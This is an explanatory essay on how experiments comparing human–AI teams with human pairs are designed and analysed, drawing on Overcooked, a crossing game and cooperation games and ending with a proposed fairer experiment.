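A program can choose an action on every frame of a game, far more often than a person can. In Overcooked, this speed may raise the team's score because the agent does most of the cooking itself, or lower it because the agent keeps blocking a partner who can't react in time. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent's choices fit with the person's.

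Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, separated an agent's speed from its choices. They trained an agent through self-play and tested it with people in two studies. In the first, it acted on every frame. In the second, it chose actions the same way but waited between them, with waiting times drawn from games between people. Everyone played 20 rounds, and 62 pairs of people served as the baseline for both studies.

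To compare the teams, they divided the average number of soups that human-AI teams delivered by the average of the better single-type team:

complementarity ratio = human-AI teams / max(human pairs, AI pairs)

A ratio above 1 would mean that mixed teams did better than both all-human and all-agent teams. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed agent.

The rise in the ratio overstates how much the mixed teams improved, because slowing the agent also lowered the AI pairs' score, which is the denominator. Suppose AI pairs deliver 24 soups when fast and 8 when slowed, while mixed teams deliver 3 with the fast agent and 6 with the slowed one. The ratio then rises sixfold, from 0.125 to 0.75, although the mixed teams only doubled their deliveries.

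In the second study, human pairs and AI pairs did about equally well, so 0.75 means that mixed teams delivered roughly three quarters as many soups as human pairs, a statistically reliable difference. Matching the agent's pace to a person's therefore didn't make it as good a partner as a person.

Slowing the agent changed how the partners shared the work. With the fast agent, people did more than the agent on every task Roessling and colleagues counted: putting onions in pots, filling dishes and delivering them. With the slowed agent, the workload was more balanced and the roles were clearer, with the agent contributing more to the onions and people more to the dishes and deliveries.

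The faster agent did less of the work, probably because it had trained only with partners who acted as often as it did. If an agent acts ten times for each human action, the human stands still for nine steps out of ten, which a copy of the agent would rarely do. Roessling and colleagues mention this limitation. The poor result at full speed may therefore come from unfamiliar partners rather than speed itself, and an agent trained with slow partners might cope well without being slowed down.

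Other researchers have slowed their agents for the sake of the people playing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HSP, one of the Overcooked agents that Biswas and colleagues later tested. In earlier trials, Yu, Gao and colleagues had found that people felt uncomfortable with a much faster agent and could contribute little to the score, so the researchers inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's steps.

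A fixed pause brings the agent's average speed closer to a person's but leaves its rhythm regular. Waiting times drawn from human games vary as people's do, but the agent may still pause at the wrong moments. People tend to hesitate when something unexpected happens, whereas an agent with randomly drawn pauses may hesitate when its path is clear and react instantly when the path is blocked.

The right speed for testing an agent depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who plans to use an agent at full speed needs to know how well people work with it at that speed. To find out whether its choices are as good as a person's, researchers should slow it down. Testing at both speeds, as Roessling and colleagues did, shows how much of the result depends on speed.

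### Who people think they are playing with

Yang and colleagues wanted to prevent people from playing differently because they knew their partner was an AI. They told the 24 people in the live test that the pairing worked as in the earlier experiment, in which participants mostly played each other. In fact, each of the three people in a session was playing a separate agent. The result therefore applies when people have little reason to recognise that their partner is an AI.

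Attig and colleagues revealed the partner's identity between the Hanabi games and the questionnaire, so knowing it could affect students' ratings but not how they played. The rule-based agent's slightly lower cooperativity rating may partly reflect what students think of programs in general. Having half the students rate their partner before the reveal would show how much.

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only what they tell people about the partner. Most of these experiments use economic games, where players have time to think and can't collide.

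Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and a program in each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by half, and the four players split it equally. A player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in, although the group as a whole gained. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI.

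Among the 236 people in the final sample, contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels. The data ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player received per round. But people usually gave around 40 tokens, so the label could still have changed a typical contribution by up to about an eighth. Mutzner and colleagues had not preregistered this test.

Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had given what. The program always gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, but this made no reliable difference to what people contributed. Since people didn't noticeably react to how much the program gave, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its label.

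Labels mattered more when people faced a single partner. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Everyone played 50 rounds against each of three opponents described as a person, a rule-based program and a language model, but all three were the same language model. People cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed person and in about 48% with either of the others. They also took 14% longer to decide against the supposed person than against the supposed language model, and 21% longer than against the supposed rule-based program. The sample was small, and the difference in cooperation came mainly from the men.

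In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) found a smaller gap in the same game. Their 402 participants cooperated 52% of the time with partners labelled human and 49% with partners labelled AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also said what they expected their partner to do. When they defected against an AI, they expected it to cooperate in 40.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for a human. Similar rates of cooperation can therefore hide different motives, since people knowingly took advantage of the AI in about 21% of all choices and of the human in about 14%.

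The crossing game is more like these one-to-one games than like the shared fund. A player sees exactly what the other does, and can take advantage of a car by speeding up if they expect it to brake. Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that having two other people in the group may have weakened the effect of the label, and the crossing game has only two players. The social-norm agent might therefore do worse if people knew what it was. But six seconds may be too short for them to think about anything except the other player's movements.

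A direct test would have people play with both human partners and the agent, with and without knowing which is which. Researchers can do this without lying by telling one group that a partner may be a person or a program, and telling the other group which it is before each game. Suppose the agent's pairs kept their average of 120 points when people didn't know but fell to 104 when they did, while human pairs scored 84 either way. The agent's lead would shrink from 36 points to 20, and the other 16 would depend on people not knowing what their partner was.

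### What each side knows

The social-norm prompt gave a language model running figures for SVO and game entropy and explained what these look like in good games. The human players used for comparison had seen only two animations.

In the live test, the agent no longer received these signals, but it had learned from the decisions of a model that used them. It did receive both players' distances from the crossing and their estimated arrival times. If a pedestrian is 6 metres away walking at 1.5 metres per second, and a car is 15 metres away moving at 3 metres per second, the pedestrian will arrive in 4 seconds and the car in 5. The agent receives these times as numbers, while a person has to judge them from two pictures moving at different speeds.

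The advice in the prompt may have helped as much as the measurements. Yang and colleagues worked out the norms by comparing thousands of human games, while each player in the human-human experiment had seen only their own 108 games. Two people who had read the same advice might also have scored well above 84.

Coached human pairs would test this. If they also averaged about 120 points, the agent's lead would show the value of good advice, which people could use without any AI. If they stayed near 84, the agent would seem to be better at applying the advice, perhaps because it doesn't forget it or hesitate.

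It can be fair to give an agent more information than people have. A self-driving car will have its sensors on the street, so a test of how well pedestrians interact with it should include those sensors. The unequal information becomes a problem when researchers use the result to argue that the agent understands human norms better than people do.

### What each side is playing for

Paying people by rank may have made them less willing to help a partner, with the size of the effect depending on how many people were ranked together. In a ranking of three, the partner would be one of only two rivals, but in a ranking of all 96 participants, the partner's extra points would hardly affect a person's own rank.

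Yang and colleagues describe this pay scheme only for the human-human experiment. If the 24 people in the live test earned a fixed fee, they had less reason to insist on going first, which could have reduced collisions whoever their partner was. The agent had no ranking at stake either. It was prompted to maximise its own points, but also to take the more yielding role when both sides were pushing ahead.

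Other studies avoided the problem with simpler payment rules. Roessling and colleagues paid people 20 cents for every dish the team delivered, so both partners in a human pair had the same incentive. Jiang and colleagues paid people a fixed rate for their own points. This kept the conflict of interest in the game, but a partner's success didn't reduce anyone's pay.

### Learning while the test is running

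An agent that has finished training plays its first test game as well as its last. In a human pair, both partners may still be learning, so the human average includes the early mistakes of two beginners. Suppose the scores in the crossing game had developed like this:

| Part of the session | Two people | Person and agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First third** | 70 | 115 | 64% |
| **Middle third** | 85 | 120 | 41% |
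| **Last third** | 97 | 125 | 29% |
| **Whole session** | 84 | 120 | 43% |

The figures for each third are invented, but they average out to the reconstructed scores. In this example, the agent would help beginners a lot and people with half an hour's practice much less. If the trend continued, the lead might eventually disappear. The overall average would be the same if the lead stayed at 43% throughout.

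Each person in the human-human experiment played 108 games, including those against the rule-based program, while each person in the live test played 72. If the extra practice raised the human pairs' average, it made the agent's lead look smaller. Both experiments divided the games into six blocks, so publishing the average for each block would show how much people improved.

Practice can also favour human pairs because both players can adjust to each other. Two people who play 20 rounds of Overcooked together can settle on who fetches the dishes, for example. If an agent doesn't learn during the test, only its human partner can adapt over many rounds. The gap that Roessling and colleagues found between mixed teams and human pairs might therefore be smaller in the first few rounds than in the last.

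Yu and colleagues gave people time to adjust before any scores counted. Over 90% of their 60 volunteers had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with four agents for as long as they liked, then played 24 games in which they tried to score as high as possible. This works well for comparing agents, but a comparison with human pairs would need to give people the same free play with a human partner.

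Research on decision aids suggests that the chance to learn can considerably affect a comparison. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed those studies to see whether people had been able to learn when to rely on the AI.

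People found out the right answer after a decision in only 10 of the 74. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), human-AI teams tended to beat the better partner alone when people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results, and feedback without explanations made no clear difference. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

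These were mostly tasks such as classifying images or predicting house prices, in which a person considers an AI's answer. At a crossing, nobody has time to read an explanation, and players see after every game who passed first and how many points they got, so the size of the effect doesn't apply there. But a similar problem could arise if human pairs saw their scores after each round and human-AI pairs didn't.

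### Different people in each group

Yang and colleagues recruited separate groups for the human-human and human-AI games. Both were half men and half women, with an average age of 32. The groups could still have differed in skill at the game, but the spread of the human scores makes it unlikely that chance in recruitment explains the whole lead.

Groups that were similar at first can come to differ when people drop out. Roessling and colleagues excluded people with missing data, incomplete rounds or no useful contribution. This removed 45% of the people recruited for human pairs, compared with 10% of those paired with the fast agent and 22% of those paired with the slowed one.

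A human pair's data probably becomes unusable as soon as one member's does. If a quarter of people gave unusable data, 56% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75) would remain, close to the 55% that did. The remaining human pairs therefore consisted of two reliable players, and may have done better than two randomly chosen people. This could explain some of the slowed agent's deficit. Having the same people play with both kinds of partner would remove much of the problem, because anyone who dropped out would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

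### Thousands of games, 32 groups

The 3,456 human games came from only 32 groups of three people, each of which contributed 108 games. If two players in a group both refuse to brake, their collisions recur throughout that group's games. A statistical test that treats every game as independent would count the same pair's behavior as new evidence each time.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the previous section's example, human pairs collided in 10.9% of games, and a collision scored 375 points less than a typical safe crossing. The variation in single games from collisions alone is then

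standard deviation of one game = 375 × √(0.109 × 0.891) ≈ 117 points

If all games were independent, the averages of groups of 108 games would have a standard deviation of about 117/√108, or 11 points. The standard deviation across the 32 groups is actually about 24 points. The 3,456 games therefore give an estimate of the overall average about as precise as 750 independent games would.

The margin of error on the human average is therefore about 8.5 points instead of 4. The social-norm agent's lead of 36 points is well outside either margin, but a lead of 6 points would look reliable only with the smaller one.

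In the live test, the three people in a session never played each other, so each person can count as a separate observation. Their 18 games with the same agent still belong together, since a cautious player is cautious in all of them. Researchers can account for this with a mixed-effects model, which separates the sources of variation:

score = average + effect of partner type + effect of group + effect of person + chance

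Jiang and colleagues used such a model with an effect for each person, which suited their experiment because people never met. Mutzner and colleagues did the same, but their participants played in threes and responded to each other's contributions. Leaving out an effect for each group may have made their estimate of the label's effect look more precise than it was. A simpler solution is to average all the games of each group, or of each person who played only with agents, into one number before comparing. This loses some detail but makes it hard to overstate the sample size.

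### A fairer crossing experiment

Researchers could test whether people do better at the crossing with an agent than with each other, and whether the result changes when they know which partner is the agent. They could invite 160 people in sessions of four. In every trial, two of the four would play each other while the other two would each play the agent.

After 108 trials, each of the six possible pairs of people has played together 18 times, once for every combination of the nine starting conditions and the two ways of assigning roles. Everyone has played 54 games with people and 54 with the agent. A session would take about 45 minutes, as in the original human-human experiment.

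In half of the 40 sessions, people learn before each game whether their partner is a person or a program. In the other half, they know only that both are possible, and they rate their partners before finding out. The rest of the set-up is the same for everyone:

- The agent responds with a delay drawn from people's reaction times in practice games.
- The screen shows players the same distances and arrival times that the agent receives.
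- Everyone reads the advice that went into the agent's training.
- Players earn a fixed amount for each of their own points, whoever their partner is.
- Twenty practice games, half with people and half with the agent, don't count.

For each session, the researchers subtract the average total of the human pairs from the average total with the agent. If human pairs average 92 points and people playing with the agent average 112, that session's result is +20. The analysis then uses 40 differences, one per session, instead of thousands of games. Calculating the differences separately for each block shows whether the agent's lead shrinks with practice.

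If the differences vary between sessions about as much as the 32 human groups did, the margin of error on the agent's average lead would be about 8 points. The margin on the effect of knowing the partner's identity would be about 15 points, because that estimate comes from comparing one half of the sessions with the other. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as matching a human partner. If they chose a limit of 10 points in either direction, a lead of 2 points with a margin of error of 7 would qualify, because the plausible range runs from −5 to +9. The same lead with a margin of 15 would not, because the range would run from −13 to +17.

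People may also carry habits from one partner to the next. If the agent nearly always gives way, players may start pushing ahead with each other too, and human pairs will collide more often. The agent would then look better partly because it had made people worse partners. Ten extra sessions with only people would help detect this. If human pairs score higher in those sessions than in the mixed ones, the people-only sessions are the better baseline.
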